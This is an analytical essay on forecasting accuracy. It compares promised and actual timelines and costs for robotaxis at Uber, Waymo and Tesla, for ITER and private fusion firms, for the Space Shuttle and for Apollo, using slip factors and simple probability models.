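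In April 2019 Uber described the same programme to prospective shareholders, who could sue if it misled them. Axios' *Uber committed to self-driving cars, despite setbacks* (2019) reports that the company now predicted a long period of "hybrid autonomy", with human drivers for the foreseeable future. It had built just over 250 self-driving vehicles, about one-fiftieth of the 13,000. Legal liability was not the only reason for the change, since Uber also had a new chief executive and three more years of results.

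People closer to the cars were more pessimistic. In September 2020 Amir Efrati reported in The Information that after five years and about $2.5 billion, Uber's car could not drive more than half a mile without a problem. A manager in the self-driving unit had warned the chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, in a 1,500-word email that the unit had "simply failed to evolve". Efrati also found that many people across Uber believed the unit would lose to its rivals.

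Data that Uber had held for years supported the manager's view. In March 2017 the news site Recode obtained internal figures showing that safety drivers took over about every 0.8 miles. A takeover is not quite the same as a "problem", and Uber may have moved to harder streets, so the two numbers don't prove that the cars got worse. But they show no sign of the improvement that a fleet of thousands would have needed. Anyone inside Uber who had plotted this one measure could have made a better forecast than the one in the planning papers.

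In December 2020, Uber sold its self-driving unit, which was burning roughly $500 million a year (Fortune, 2020), to a startup called Aurora. Uber also invested $400 million in Aurora (Peers, *Uber’s Costly Exit From Self-Driving Car Business*).

### Waymo, Tesla and the sceptics

Waymo's dates were also too early. When Waymo and Jaguar announced their deal in March 2018, they said Waymo would launch a self-driving service for the public later that year. The service opened in December 2018, but with safety drivers in the cars. The driverless service opened in October 2020, 31 months after the announcement instead of the forecast 9, a slip factor of about 3.4.

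Tesla made more promises than Waymo and took longer to keep them. It had the larger fleet, with about 350 times as many Autopilot miles in early 2017 as Waymo had driven in California, but it did not offer the public rides without a safety monitor until January 2026, more than five years after Waymo. Waymo used detailed maps and laser sensors, while Tesla relied on cameras and data from its customers' cars. Tesla's mileage was real private information, but it did not measure how close the software was to driving without supervision.

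Outsiders could also be misled. In 2016 Tesla released a video of a car that seemed to drive itself. A writer for The Dispatch who had doubted Musk says the video seemed to prove the doubters wrong, until a former Tesla engineer testified that he had helped stage it.

Musk's forecasts were still too early after the service started. In 2025 he planned to have 500 robotaxis by the end of the year. 刘 (2026), in *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后*, found that in June 2026 Tesla had about 20 running without supervision, all in Austin, Texas, while Waymo had 577 authorised robotaxis in the state. Musk said he was waiting for the next version of the software before expanding. Tesla's fleet probably passed 500 that autumn, which would give a slip factor between 2.5 and 3.

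Rodney Brooks, the best-known sceptic, erred in the other direction. Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of Roomba vacuum cleaners, published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018. He thought that no large American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even in a restricted area. Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024, about 6.5 years after his prediction, when he had expected it to take at least 14. Most passengers would say that the service meets Brooks's condition, since nobody in the car is driving. A strict sceptic might object that the cars still get help from people. Hubbard counts about 4 remote assistance stops for every 100 rides in California.

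Other sceptics went too far in the same way. The Mind Matters article that mocked Uber's projections also said that self-driving cars were "nowhere close" to being safer than human drivers.

The best forecast was a modest one from an outsider. Gizmodo Australia's *How are you enjoying your autonomous car?* cites a 2017 McKinsey report that said cars able to drive themselves within set limits would probably appear within five years. Waymo's appeared in three. The article also credits Honda with a more realistic timetable than its competitors, so some insiders in the car industry did resist the general optimism.

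The companies that delivered typically took two to four times as long as they had predicted, while Brooks predicted a wait about twice as long as the actual one. Someone in 2018 who doubled or tripled Waymo's predicted wait for a public driverless service would have been closer than someone who believed either Waymo or Brooks. The same correction would have failed for Ford, Lyft and Uber.

### The forecasts now outstanding

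Waymo set a target of a million paid rides a week by the end of 2026. Stumpf reports that it also wanted 8,000 vehicles by then. The targets are consistent, because 8,000 vehicles at October's rate of about 125 rides a week each would provide a million rides. Meeting them required Waymo to double its weekly rides and its fleet in about ten weeks.

California provides most of Waymo's rides, and the state data that Hubbard analysed make a doubling look very unlikely. Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week there in September, a record, but only 8 percent above its April peak. Between the second and third quarters, its cars drove 18 percent more miles in the state but gave 3 percent fewer rides, and 47.9 percent of the miles had no passenger aboard. The data don't show why, though an earlier halt to freeway rides, which Waymo lifted only at the end of July, may have contributed. The ban followed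 in November, and with a few weeks of the year left, Waymo was still far short of a million rides a week.

Waymo plans to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, paid for partly with $5 billion of new debt (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). It planned the same number in 2018. If Waymo meets the new date, the original plan will have a slip factor of about 2.1, even counting cars of every make.

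Waymo had about 1,500 vehicles in May 2025 and 4,000 in October 2026, so its fleet has doubled about once a year. At that pace it would have about 9,000 at the end of 2027. Waymo's managers know things that the trend leaves out, such as their orders with Hyundai, which expects to build tens of thousands of robotaxis for them. But in 2018 Waymo also had a carmaker ready to supply 20,000 vehicles, and it didn't have enough places where the cars could work without a driver. The freeway ban has just reduced the number of places where they can.

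Tesla is growing faster from a much smaller base. Its Cybercabs, which have no steering wheels, started carrying passengers in Austin on 3 September 2026. By 19 November, Tesla was running robotaxis in eight cities in Texas and Florida, with Cybercabs in two of them (Kothari, *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*). Its robotaxis in the San Francisco Bay Area still had supervising drivers. Riders had spotted only 518 of the 1,107 Cybercabs on the Texas list, which Tesla keeps itself (Hale, 2026, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*).

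Tesla also depends on a regulator. The federal road safety agency sent the company 21 requests about how it had certified that a car without a steering wheel meets safety standards, and gave it until 30 October to reply. Musk says that Tesla will eventually have two million Cybercabs in the United States, but he has not given a date, so nobody can score the forecast.

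## ITER, private fusion firms and schedules with many dependent parts

The builders of ITER, the magnetic fusion reactor in the south of France, control much less of their technology than robotaxi companies do, because they can't start the machine until suppliers on three continents have delivered parts that fit together.

ITER is a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped vessel in which magnetic fields hold a hydrogen plasma while it gets hot enough to fuse. Its main goal, according to ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024), is to produce 500 megawatts of fusion heat from 50 megawatts of heating, in pulses of 400 seconds, but ITER will not generate electricity.

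ITER's members are the European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. They contribute mostly by building parts at home and shipping them to France. GAO's *Fusion Energy* (2014) puts the EU's share of construction at about 45 percent, since it is the host, and each other member's at about 9 percent. Every member wanted its own industry to learn from the work, so the members divided up even single components. Science (2014) reported that six nations were making the superconducting cable for the magnets, and that Korea and Europe were each making part of the vacuum vessel, the chamber that holds the plasma. The ITER Organization, a central staff in France, oversees the design and assembles the parts.

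### Four official schedules

In 2006 ITER's members agreed on a plan to spend €5 billion and switch the machine on in 2016, according to Scientific American's *World's Largest Fusion Project Is in Big Trouble, New Documents Reveal*. The usual milestone has been first plasma, when the machine makes a plasma for the first time. The experiments that justify the project use deuterium and tritium (D–T) and come years later.

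The cost figures below for 2006 come from Scientific American, those for 2014 from Science, those for 2016 from Feore's *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global* (2026), and those for 2024 from Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*.

| Plan | First operation | D–T operation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | about 2021 | €5 billion |
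| 2010 | 2019 | 2027 | at least €16 billion by 2014 |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2035 | about €20 billion |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 | €5 billion more |

Sources date the second plan differently. Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014) says the 2019 date goes back to 2008, but GAO says the ITER Council, the members' governing body, approved the official schedule in July 2010. By 2014 the official date for first plasma had moved to 2020.

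ITER has not run yet, so its slip factors are not final. The next table uses whole calendar years. Its second column gives the minimum slip factor, which is the time that had passed by the end of 2026 divided by the time forecast.

| Plan | First operation, slip so far | First operation, if 2034 holds | D–T, if 2039 holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 2010 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 2016 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

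All four plans, made over 18 years, put first operation nine or ten years away.

The middle column makes the 2016 plan look worse than it was. Its first plasma was to be a brief test at 100,000 amperes, with important parts still missing, and the machine would not have reached its full current of 15 million amperes until 2033. The 2024 plan drops the test. Research would start in 2034 with a more complete machine, which would reach full magnetic energy in 2036. Comparing 2036 with 2033 gives a slip factor of 1.2.

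The cost is harder to pin down than the dates. Members value their contributions in a virtual currency, the ITER unit of account, and each calculates its actual spending in its own currency. A recent estimate put the whole project at €22 billion, yet Feore reports that European auditors put the EU's contribution alone at €25.8 billion in October 2025, so the two figures can't be measuring the same thing. The American share is better documented. When the members signed the agreement, the Energy Department expected to spend $1.1 billion. By 2013 its estimate had risen to $3.9 billion, and its own reviewers thought $4 billion to $6.5 billion more likely.

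### Good schedules for the parts, a poor date for the whole

By May 2013 every ITER component or system had a detailed schedule, according to Fusion Power Associates' *ITER Update* (2013). GAO checked the schedules for the two most expensive US items, the central magnet modules and the cooling water system, and found that they fully or substantially met its reliability standards.

If a machine needs ten parts, and each has an independent 80 percent chance of arriving on time, the chance that all ten do is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. For an 80 percent chance that all ten arrive on time, each part would need about a 98 percent chance.

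The expected delay can be large even when no supplier is optimistic. Suppose ten suppliers forecast the same delivery date, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 12 months. Assembly has to wait for the last part, and the largest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard deviations, so the machine will be about 18 months late on average.

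Delays to real parts are not independent, because a late design or a budget cut delays many suppliers at once. If each part's own chance of delay stays the same, shared delays make it more likely that all the parts are on time. Suppose a shared problem has a 10 percent chance of delaying all ten parts, and that without it each part has an 88.9 percent chance of being on time. Each part still has an 80 percent chance overall, but the chance that all ten are on time is 0.9 × 0.889¹⁰, or 28 percent, compared with 11 percent if the delays were independent.

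But rework lowers the odds, since a part can arrive on time and not fit. If each of the ten has a 5 percent chance of needing repair, the 28 percent falls to 17. Repairing one part can also force changes to others. Bernard Bigot, then ITER's director-general, complained in *Nuclear physics*, a comment for the journal Nature, that any modification to the vessel affected other components and set off an almost endless exchange between his staff, the members and their suppliers. If each change forces r further changes on average, one change leads to a total of 1/(1 − r), counting itself, which is two when r is 0.5 and five when r is 0.8.

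ITER counts a million components in the machine and its systems, so its schedule depends on tracking how the parts affect one another. GAO found that the international schedule did not account for these effects. For example, it left out a 30-month delay in preparing the construction site. The Americans therefore could not commit to a date for their own parts, however well they had planned them. In 2013 they assumed that first plasma would come in 2023, with a year's allowance for further delay, when the official date was still 2020. Their forecast was more accurate than the official one but still much too early.

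### What the 2013 assessment found

The ITER agreement requires an outside review of management every two years. William Madia, a former director of two American national laboratories, led the 2013 review. The ITER Council let only a small number of managers and Council members read the report. The Council's chairman, Robert Iotti, told Science that people unfamiliar with the agreement might have taken the report to mean that the project was a major failure. The New Yorker published a leaked summary.

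According to GAO, the assessment found that staff had drawn up schedules they thought more realistic, but that senior managers insisted on keeping the official one and did not let staff challenge it openly. *How to Manage Such a Complex Program* (Claessens, 2020) quotes the summary's statement that "many of the best ideas were never heard nor expressed". ITER staff had used private information to produce a better forecast, but managers did not use it to set the official date. GAO's account does not establish what the managers believed, so it does not prove strategic misrepresentation.

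Other causes dated from the start of the project. In 2006, American officials believed the design was 80 to 90 percent complete, but they later learned it was about 40 percent complete. A 2007 review called for extensive changes, which delayed the specifications for the American parts. The Council also required unanimous decisions, and the assessment attributed much of the cost and delay to this rule.

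ITER replaced its director-general and made a new plan. Physics Today's *Report supports ITER's delayed schedule but not its ballooning budget* (2016) says an independent panel judged its 2025 date reasonable but objected to the extra €4.6 billion. The panel did worse than the JASON scientists who had doubted Livermore's date for laser fusion. European auditors were more cautious. Research Professional News' *Fusion and medicines projects downplay auditors' concerns* (2018) quotes their warning of further delays and cost increases, but they gave no date of their own.

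In February 2017 Bigot told American officials that progress was on schedule. A large magnet coil that was supposed to be ready to ship that month took almost three more years. Charles Seife, who wrote the Scientific American article, later sued for internal documents, which show that ITER estimated the delay at 17 months in November 2021 and about 35 months in June 2022. ITER says it has been open about missing the 2025 date since October 2020, but its website still gave December 2025 as the expected date in early July 2022.

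### Testing the defence

ITER's leaders blame the delays largely on the novelty of the machine, the division of the work among governments, and the pandemic.

ITER's novelty does not seem enough to explain why its dates have all been too early. Its volume and weight are nearly ten times those of the largest existing tokamaks, but novelty should make some forecasts too late as well as too early, and the planners of 2006 knew that nobody had built anything like it. Some of the worst faults were also fairly ordinary. Acid used to wash the metal reacted with the welds on the thermal shields, which then cracked. Sections of the vessel did not meet precisely enough, and a contractor's welders turned out to have falsified qualifications. Meanwhile, the giant magnets, which will store almost 40 times as much energy as the current record holder, are finished.

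The division of work among ITER's members is a better excuse for slowness than for bad forecasts. Iotti admitted that the members had knowingly built in inefficiencies. In Physics Today's *New ITER head is confident the fusion energy project will succeed*, Bigot contrasted ITER with the physics laboratory CERN, whose members share a culture and technical standards. ITER's members had chosen these arrangements in 2006, so the schedule could have allowed for them from the beginning.

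The pandemic explains less of ITER's delay than the official account suggests. Workers finished the late coil in January 2020, before Covid had shut any European factory. In April 2020 they finished a vessel sector that had been due at the end of 2017, and by then ITER had already moved the start of assembly from 2018 to 2020. In its 2024 statement, ITER also conceded that some of the planning was too optimistic.

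### ITER in late 2026

On 25 and 26 November, ITER's crew lowered the seventh of the tokamak's nine 40-degree slices into place (Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026)). According to Guancha's *全球最大“人造太阳”建造有了新进展* (2026), the ITER Organization says that assembly is six months ahead of the 2024 plan, that all the large parts for the core are on site, and that it expects to install the last two slices by the second quarter of 2027.

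This is better evidence than any earlier assurance, because the crew has now done the same job seven times and ITER no longer has to wait for the largest parts. But the crew was already almost six months ahead in July (World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026)), so the lead has stopped growing. Workers still have to weld the slices into one sealed chamber, fit the equipment inside it and test everything together, and nobody has done any of this on a tokamak of this size.

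### Private fusion firms

Private fusion firms avoid ITER's politics, build smaller machines and make many of the critical parts themselves. They also need investors, who have put €11.5 billion of venture capital into fusion start-ups worldwide, according to the European Commission.

| Firm | Forecast | Position | Slip factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helion | November 2021: net electricity in 2024 | None announced by February 2026 | at least 1.4 |
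| Commonwealth Fusion Systems | December 2021: net energy by 2025 | In January 2026, planned to switch on in 2027 | 1.5 if it succeeds by the end of 2027 |
| TAE Technologies | January 2019: commercial within five years | In December 2025, planned first power in 2031 | 2.4 if 2031 holds |

Helion, based in Washington State, wants to draw electricity directly from the plasma as it pushes back against the magnets, without a steam turbine. In 2014 its chief executive talked of breaking even in about three years. Its seventh prototype, Polaris, started running around the end of 2024, by which time it was supposed to have produced net electricity. In February 2026 Helion announced that Polaris had reached 150 million degrees, which is progress in physics but not the net electricity it had forecast. The company has agreed to supply Microsoft with power from 2028 and began work on the site in 2025.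 Helion has said that it would owe penalties for missing the date, which makes this promise a little more informative than one in a press release.

Commonwealth, an MIT spin-off, is building a compact tokamak called SPARC with stronger magnets than ITER's. When the company started in 2018, it and MIT aimed to put fusion power on the grid by 2033, and it still plans a power plant in Virginia for the early 2030s. SPARC has slipped by about two years while the plant's date has hardly moved, so the planned gap between the experiment and the plant that depends on it has shrunk from about eight years to about six.

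TAE's forecast is hard to score because "commercial" is vague, and its chief executive may have meant the start of sales or licensing. The firm gave its date of 2031 when it announced a merger with Trump Media. Helion and Commonwealth made their 2021 forecasts alongside funding rounds of $500 million and $1.8 billion. A firm with a slower schedule would have had a harder time raising the money, though this doesn't show that the firms disbelieved their dates.

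The European Commission has been more cautious. On 2 December 2026 it published a plan to have rules and finance ready by 2034 so that companies can build commercial plants. Feore notes that 2034 is not a target date for electricity. The Commission also wants two pilot facilities, neither of which would generate power, to start in the early 2030s.

### The 1976 plan

The best-known fusion forecast depended on funding, a condition people usually leave out. In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration, a predecessor of the Energy Department, published a plan for magnetic fusion with five levels of funding. At the highest level, a demonstration power plant would run in 1990. At three lower levels, the dates were 1993, 1998 and 2005. The plan gave no date for flat funding, because the programme might never get that far.

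Congress did not fund any of the four dated options. In 1980 it passed a law calling for a demonstration plant around the turn of the century, but it did not provide the money. After inflation, the 1990s budget was well below the level at which the planners had expected that no plant would be built. People nevertheless cite the plan as a failed prediction that fusion would arrive in the 1990s.

A conditional forecast can't be scored when its condition fails. To turn it into an ordinary forecast, one needs the probability of the condition as well:

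P(plant by 1998) = P(funded) × P(on time, if funded),

ignoring the small chance of success without the money. If the planners had thought funding 20 percent likely, and success by 1998 an even bet once they had it, their forecast for 1998 would have been 10 percent. The plan gave dates for each budget but no odds that Congress would approve it.

The planners might have missed their 1998 date even with full funding. Experiments didn't show until the early 1980s that tokamak plasmas hold their heat less well the harder they are heated, which is one reason ITER has to be so big. ITER got most of its money and is still taking at least twice as long as first scheduled. Doubling the planners' 22 years, from 1976 to 1998, would put the demonstration plant in 2020.

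ITER's current dates also depend on funding. Barabaschi (2025), the present director-general, wrote that the Council had signalled approval of the schedule but had approved the costs only to the end of 2028, subject to agreement from the members' governments.

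## Space Shuttle forecasts made to win approval

NASA's forecasts for the Space Shuttle would help to decide whether the agency got the money to build it. The Shuttle was to be a winged spacecraft that carried satellites and astronauts into orbit, landed on a runway and flew again. In 1971 NASA had to persuade President Nixon's budget office that this would be cheaper than throwing away a rocket on every launch.

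NASA paid Mathematica, the consulting firm of the economist Oskar Morgenstern, to make the comparison. Heiss and Morgenstern (1972), in *Economic Analysis of the Space Shuttle System*, found that the Shuttle would pay for itself at about 25 to 30 flights a year. NASA and the Aerospace Corporation, which advised the Air Force, supplied the mission lists, which had the Shuttle flying much more often than that.

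| Forecast | Flights | Period | Flights a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1971, mission list | 736 | 1978–1990 | 57 |
| January 1972, Mathematica's higher case | 624 | 1979–1990 | 52 |
| January 1972, without some military missions | 514 | 1979–1990 | 43 |
| March 1972, NASA | 581 | 1979–1990 | 48 |
| April 1973, NASA | 779 | to 1991 | 60 or more |
| Actual | 38 | to the end of 1990 | 3 |

NASA's two totals come from GAO's *Analysis of Cost Estimates for the Space Shuttle and Two Alternate Programs* (1973). NASA also advertised a cost of $160 per pound put into orbit, or about $10.4 million for a flight with a full load of 65,000 pounds.

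### What the Shuttle did

The Shuttle flew 135 times between April 1981 and July 2011, with a peak of nine flights in 1985. Heiss and Morgenstern had assumed it would enter service in 1979, so the slip factor for the first flight is only 1.2 or 1.3, better than Orion's. The flight-rate forecast was much worse, since the Shuttle's total over thirty years was less than half of the 300 flights that Heiss and Morgenstern needed in the first twelve.

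Roger Pielke and Radford Byerly of the University of Colorado put the Shuttle's total cost from 1971 to 2010 at $192 billion in 2010 dollars, or about $1.5 billion a flight (Pielke 2011, *Space Shuttle Costs*). The average for the operating years alone is $1.2 billion a flight. NASA had advertised $10.4 million a flight, which is about $46 million in 2010 dollars, so the operating-years average was 26 times NASA's figure.

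That comparison is a little unfair, because the advertised figure assumed a fleet flying every week. Comparing total spending is fairer. Using NASA's 1972 estimates, GAO put the Shuttle's total launch costs through 1990, including development, at $16.1 billion in 1971 dollars, or about $71 billion in 2010 dollars. Pielke's yearly figures for the same period add up to about $98 billion. NASA therefore spent roughly 1.4 times what it had forecast and got one-fifteenth of the flights it had forecast. The spending comparison is loose because the estimate included a "space tug" that NASA never built. Nearly all of the error was in the number of flights, on which the economic case depended.

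Pielke and Byerly made their own forecast in 1992. They had eight years of the Shuttle's record to work from, which forecasters in 1972 did not, and used it to predict the next twenty years. They expected each flight to cost about $800 million, but the true figure was about $1 billion. They also expected eight flights a year, and NASA managed 4.7. Because they overestimated NASA's spending too, the two errors partly cancelled in the cost per flight.

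### How the approval test raised the flight rate

*The Space Shuttle Decision* (Heppenheimer 1999), a history that NASA published, describes how the Shuttle forecasts changed during more than two years of bargaining with the budget office. In August 1969 the office compared the Shuttle with the Titan III, an existing rocket. The Shuttle would cost a great deal in the 1970s and save money in the 1980s, and the office wanted to discount future savings at 10 percent a year. At that rate a dollar saved in 1980 was worth 42 cents in 1971, and a dollar saved in 1990 was worth 16. The Shuttle would have earned a return of only 1.5 percent on its development cost at 28 flights a year, and 9 percent at 55 flights, close to the 10 percent it needed. The easiest way to improve the projected return was therefore to assume more flights.

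NASA, the Air Force and a satellite company then listed what they hoped to launch up to twenty years ahead, and the Aerospace Corporation converted these lists into 736 flights. Mathematica defended the total by saying that American launches from 1964 to 1969 would have filled about 51 Shuttle flights a year. But NASA's budgets had peaked in those years, and many of the launches had carried small spy satellites that the Air Force was about to replace with a larger model it would launch less often. William Niskanen, an economist at the budget office, said that even the lowest of the flight totals "strains credibility."

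Even with 736 flights, the Aerospace Corporation estimated that launches would cost more with the Shuttle ($18.3 billion) than with existing rockets ($14.7 billion), according to Heppenheimer. Any savings had to come from the satellites. Robert Lindley, the NASA engineer in charge of the early economic studies, argued that a roomy cargo bay would let manufacturers build heavier, simpler satellites, and that astronauts could repair them in orbit. On these assumptions, the estimated cost of the satellites fell from $43.6 billion to $25.9 billion, which made the Shuttle much cheaper overall. The forecast now relied on satellite makers changing how they worked. According to Joseph McGolrick, a NASA manager, the satellite owners NASA asked had no interest in repairs because a satellite near the end of its life was "effectively, garbage".

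A high flight rate also required NASA to carry nearly everything the country launched. According to a December 1971 budget office memo, NASA planned to replace every American expendable booster with the Shuttle. NASA therefore had to satisfy the Air Force, which wanted a cargo bay 60 feet long, a 65,000-pound payload, and the ability to glide 1,100 nautical miles to either side of the orbital path when landing. Gliding that far took large delta wings and more heat protection, which added weight and cost.

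Meanwhile, the budget office was pushing down the Shuttle's development cost. From May 1971 it held NASA's total budget roughly flat, which left about $1 billion for the Shuttle in its most expensive year. The contractors' estimates show what NASA gave up to stay within that limit.

| Design | Development | Most expensive year | Cost per flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages, both fully reusable | $9.9 billion | up to $2.3 billion | $4.6 million |
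| Disposable fuel tank, two solid-fuel boosters | $4.3 billion | $0.7 billion | $9.9 million |

NASA built a version of the second design. Heiss and Morgenstern said openly that most of the development savings came from raising operating costs. They thought this was a good trade because the Shuttle would still beat existing rockets at $10 million a flight. But a design that needs more work between flights also makes a high flight rate harder to reach. Physics Today's *Cheap access to space still a distant dream* (2011) cites a workforce of 35,000 to service and maintain the vehicles.

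By January 1972, Heiss and Morgenstern had estimated that the 514-flight plan would bring benefits of $10.2 billion (standard deviation $0.94 billion) and cost $7.5 billion (standard deviation $0.96 billion). If the errors are independent and normal, the Shuttle had about a 2 percent chance of failing to pay for itself. The standard deviations allowed for uncertainty about prices but treated the list of flights as fixed. Heiss and Morgenstern tried nearly 200 lists, in a range that started at 400 flights.

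After the Shuttle was approved, NASA raised its flight forecast again, from 581 to 779, while GAO was still checking the lower estimate. The claimed savings rose from $5.2 billion to $16 billion, but GAO had time to test only the older numbers. Discounted at 10 percent, NASA's own figures put the cost through 1990 at $14.4 billion for the Shuttle and $14.2 billion for existing rockets. NASA later based its launch prices on more than fifty flights a year, according to American Spacecraft's *More, Better, Cheaper*.

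### Optimism or misrepresentation

Strategic misrepresentation means knowingly giving favourable figures to win money or approval, and the best evidence of it comes from public works. Martin Wachs, a transport planning researcher at the University of California, interviewed people who had forecast costs and passenger numbers for new transit lines. Some told him they had revised their figures until their superiors were satisfied. In 2002 the Danish planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg and two colleagues compared forecast and actual costs for 258 roads, bridges, tunnels and railways. Nearly nine in ten cost more than forecast, the average overrun was 28 percent, and the estimates had not improved in 70 years. Honest forecasters should overestimate costs as well as underestimate them, and their errors should shrink with experience, so Flyvbjerg's team concluded that the forecasters were lying.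 Flyvbjerg later found that new rail lines typically carried about half the passengers forecast, which is the closest parallel to the Shuttle's flight forecasts.

Average cost overruns don't by themselves show that forecasters meant to mislead. If governments approve the proposals that look cheapest, the approved projects will overrun on average even if every estimate was honest. Wachs's interviews are stronger evidence of intent because they record what forecasters knew.

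Plenty of evidence shows that people believed in cheap spaceflight before anyone had to prove the Shuttle would be cheap. In May 1969 Francis Clauser, an engineering dean at Caltech with no Shuttle contract to win, predicted that within a decade an ordinary citizen could afford a trip to the Moon. The engineers also had good data. Ground crews had readied the X-15 rocket plane to fly again in as little as six working days. A J-2 engine developed for Apollo had run for 6.5 hours on a test stand, with 103 starts and no overhaul.

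These data misled the engineers because the Shuttle's engine would run at more than three times the J-2's pressure. Like Livermore's designers, they had extrapolated from real tests under milder conditions. Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's 1986 report on the Challenger accident, found that the engine's builders had aimed for 55 missions. Mechanics had to replace its fuel pump after three or four missions and its oxygen pump after five or six.

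There is also evidence that people worked backwards from the answer they wanted. McGolrick recalled that Lindley charmed colleagues into giving numbers they said nobody could know, then repeated the exercise four or five times, fixing whatever still hurt the case. McGolrick called the result a "totally subjective, qualitative kind of justification". NASA's figure of $160 a pound comes closest to misrepresentation. NASA planned for the Shuttle to fly with an average load of only 12 percent of capacity, and GAO calculated that this plan would cost $3,500 a pound, including development. But NASA did say that its figure assumed a full load, so the figure was misleading rather than false.

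None of this shows that anyone at NASA privately expected ten flights a year, and the critics didn't expect so few either. A White House science panel led by Alexander Flax thought sixty flights a year absurd but assumed about forty in its own calculations, still nine times the rate the Shuttle achieved. A forecast can be badly biased without anyone lying if managers keep asking for estimates until the total is acceptable and then stop.

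The officials who asked for the 1972 forecasts and approved the Shuttle may not have believed them, either. John Sullivan, an economist at the budget office, told his superiors in October 1971 that cost-effectiveness could not justify a Shuttle. Caspar Weinberger, the office's deputy director, had already urged Nixon to protect NASA's budget, citing scientists' jobs and the fear that America's best years were behind it, and Nixon agreed. In 1973 NASA told GAO that economics was not the Shuttle's main justification.

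### Who was asked about the risk

Forecasts of how often NASA would lose a Shuttle also depended on who made them. In 1973 NASA assumed that it would lose at most one in the first 1,000 flights. Using airliners, the X-15 and the F-111 fighter as rough comparisons, GAO estimated between one and twelve losses in 581 flights. At the Shuttle's actual loss rate, NASA would have lost about nine in 581 flights.

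In 1986 Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission investigating the Challenger accident, found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that, by the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. The engineers may have had Challenger in mind when they answered, so the 110 flights after Challenger are a fairer test. The chance of at least one loss in those flights was about 67 percent by the engineers' estimate and about 0.1 percent by the managers' estimate.

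Feynman also collected estimates for the main engines alone.

| Source of the estimate | Chance of failure per flight |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

Feynman made his own estimate from the test record. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three of those failures came in the second half. He guessed there would be one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. A flight takes about 500 seconds, so that meant a 1 in 500 chance of a surprise per engine per flight, not counting faults engineers already knew about. No main engine ever destroyed a Shuttle, which fits Marshall's figure well and suggests that the independent engineer was too pessimistic.

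The estimates in the table differ among engineers as well as between engineers and managers. Rocketdyne's engineers knew the engine best, and they were about thirty times more optimistic than the engineers at Marshall, Rocketdyne's customer. Rocketdyne had an interest in defending its product, as NASA's managers did in defending their programme.

NASA managers did not base their number on the record of past launches. An Air Force range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 launches of solid-fuel rockets, and thought that great care could reduce the rate to about 1 in 100 at best. NASA officials treated a target as a forecast, replying that for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0".

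Warnings also weakened as they passed up to management. The rubber seals in the Shuttle's boosters, one of which later failed and destroyed Challenger, were not supposed to erode at all. When hot gas eroded a seal to a depth of one-third of its radius, officials called this a safety factor of three, because a seal in a test had failed only when the cut was a full radius deep.

Feynman thought the managers might have given their figure to reassure the government and keep their funding, or might have sincerely believed it because they hardly talked to their own engineers. He could not tell which. At Uber and ITER, too, staff close to the work were more pessimistic than the forecasts their organisations issued.

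## Apollo and the Human Genome Project, which met their dates

In 1961 NASA's new administrator, James Webb, was more pessimistic than his engineers, which is unusual for the head of an organization. He nearly doubled his staff's cost estimate for landing people on the Moon.

### What Apollo would cost

NASA's staff produced several estimates that year. In February a group under the engineer George Low put the cost at $7 billion. In April Robert Seamans, the agency's general manager, was thinking of $10 billion to $12 billion, according to his memoir (Seamans 1996, *Aiming at Targets*). In June a team under William Fleming listed 1,200 tasks, estimated the time, staff and money for each, and arrived at $12 billion and a landing in 1967. Seamans (2005), in *Project Apollo*, describes Low's and Fleming's studies and points out that Low's figure left out the Gemini flights, on which astronauts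 practised for Apollo, and much of the cost of buildings and operations.

Webb's figure was $20 billion. Seamans first saw it in May, in a draft of President Kennedy's speech proposing the landing, and recalls that Webb called the difference an "administrator's discount" on NASA's ability to predict costs. Accounts differ on when Webb settled on it. According to *Reevaluating NASA's Priorities*, Webb gave Kennedy a figure above $20 billion in April, before Fleming's team had started work. *Costs of Apollo and the Shuttle Program* retells an account from Piers Bizony's biography of Webb, in which Webb complained that the engineers were assuming "everything's going to work every time", and then told Congress that Apollo would cost upwards of $20 billion.

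| Date | Estimate by | Cost | First landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1958 | Air Force | $1.5 billion | 1965 |
| November 1960 | Keith Glennan, Webb's predecessor | $15 billion | – |
| December 1960 | White House science panel | $26–38 billion, plus earlier flights | after 1975 |
| February 1961 | Low's group at NASA | $7 billion | 1968–71 |
| May 1961 | Webb | $20 billion | by the end of 1969 |
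| June 1961 | Fleming's group at NASA | $12 billion | 1967 |
| Actual | | $25.8 billion | July 1969 |

The Air Force figures come from Butts and Linton (2009), *NASA's Joint Confidence Level Paradox*, and Glennan's from NASA's *Chariots for Apollo*. The final cost comes from The Planetary Society's *Project Apollo Program Obligations* (2022). Casey Dreier compiled that dataset from NASA's yearly budget papers, and its total is within 1.5 percent of the official one.

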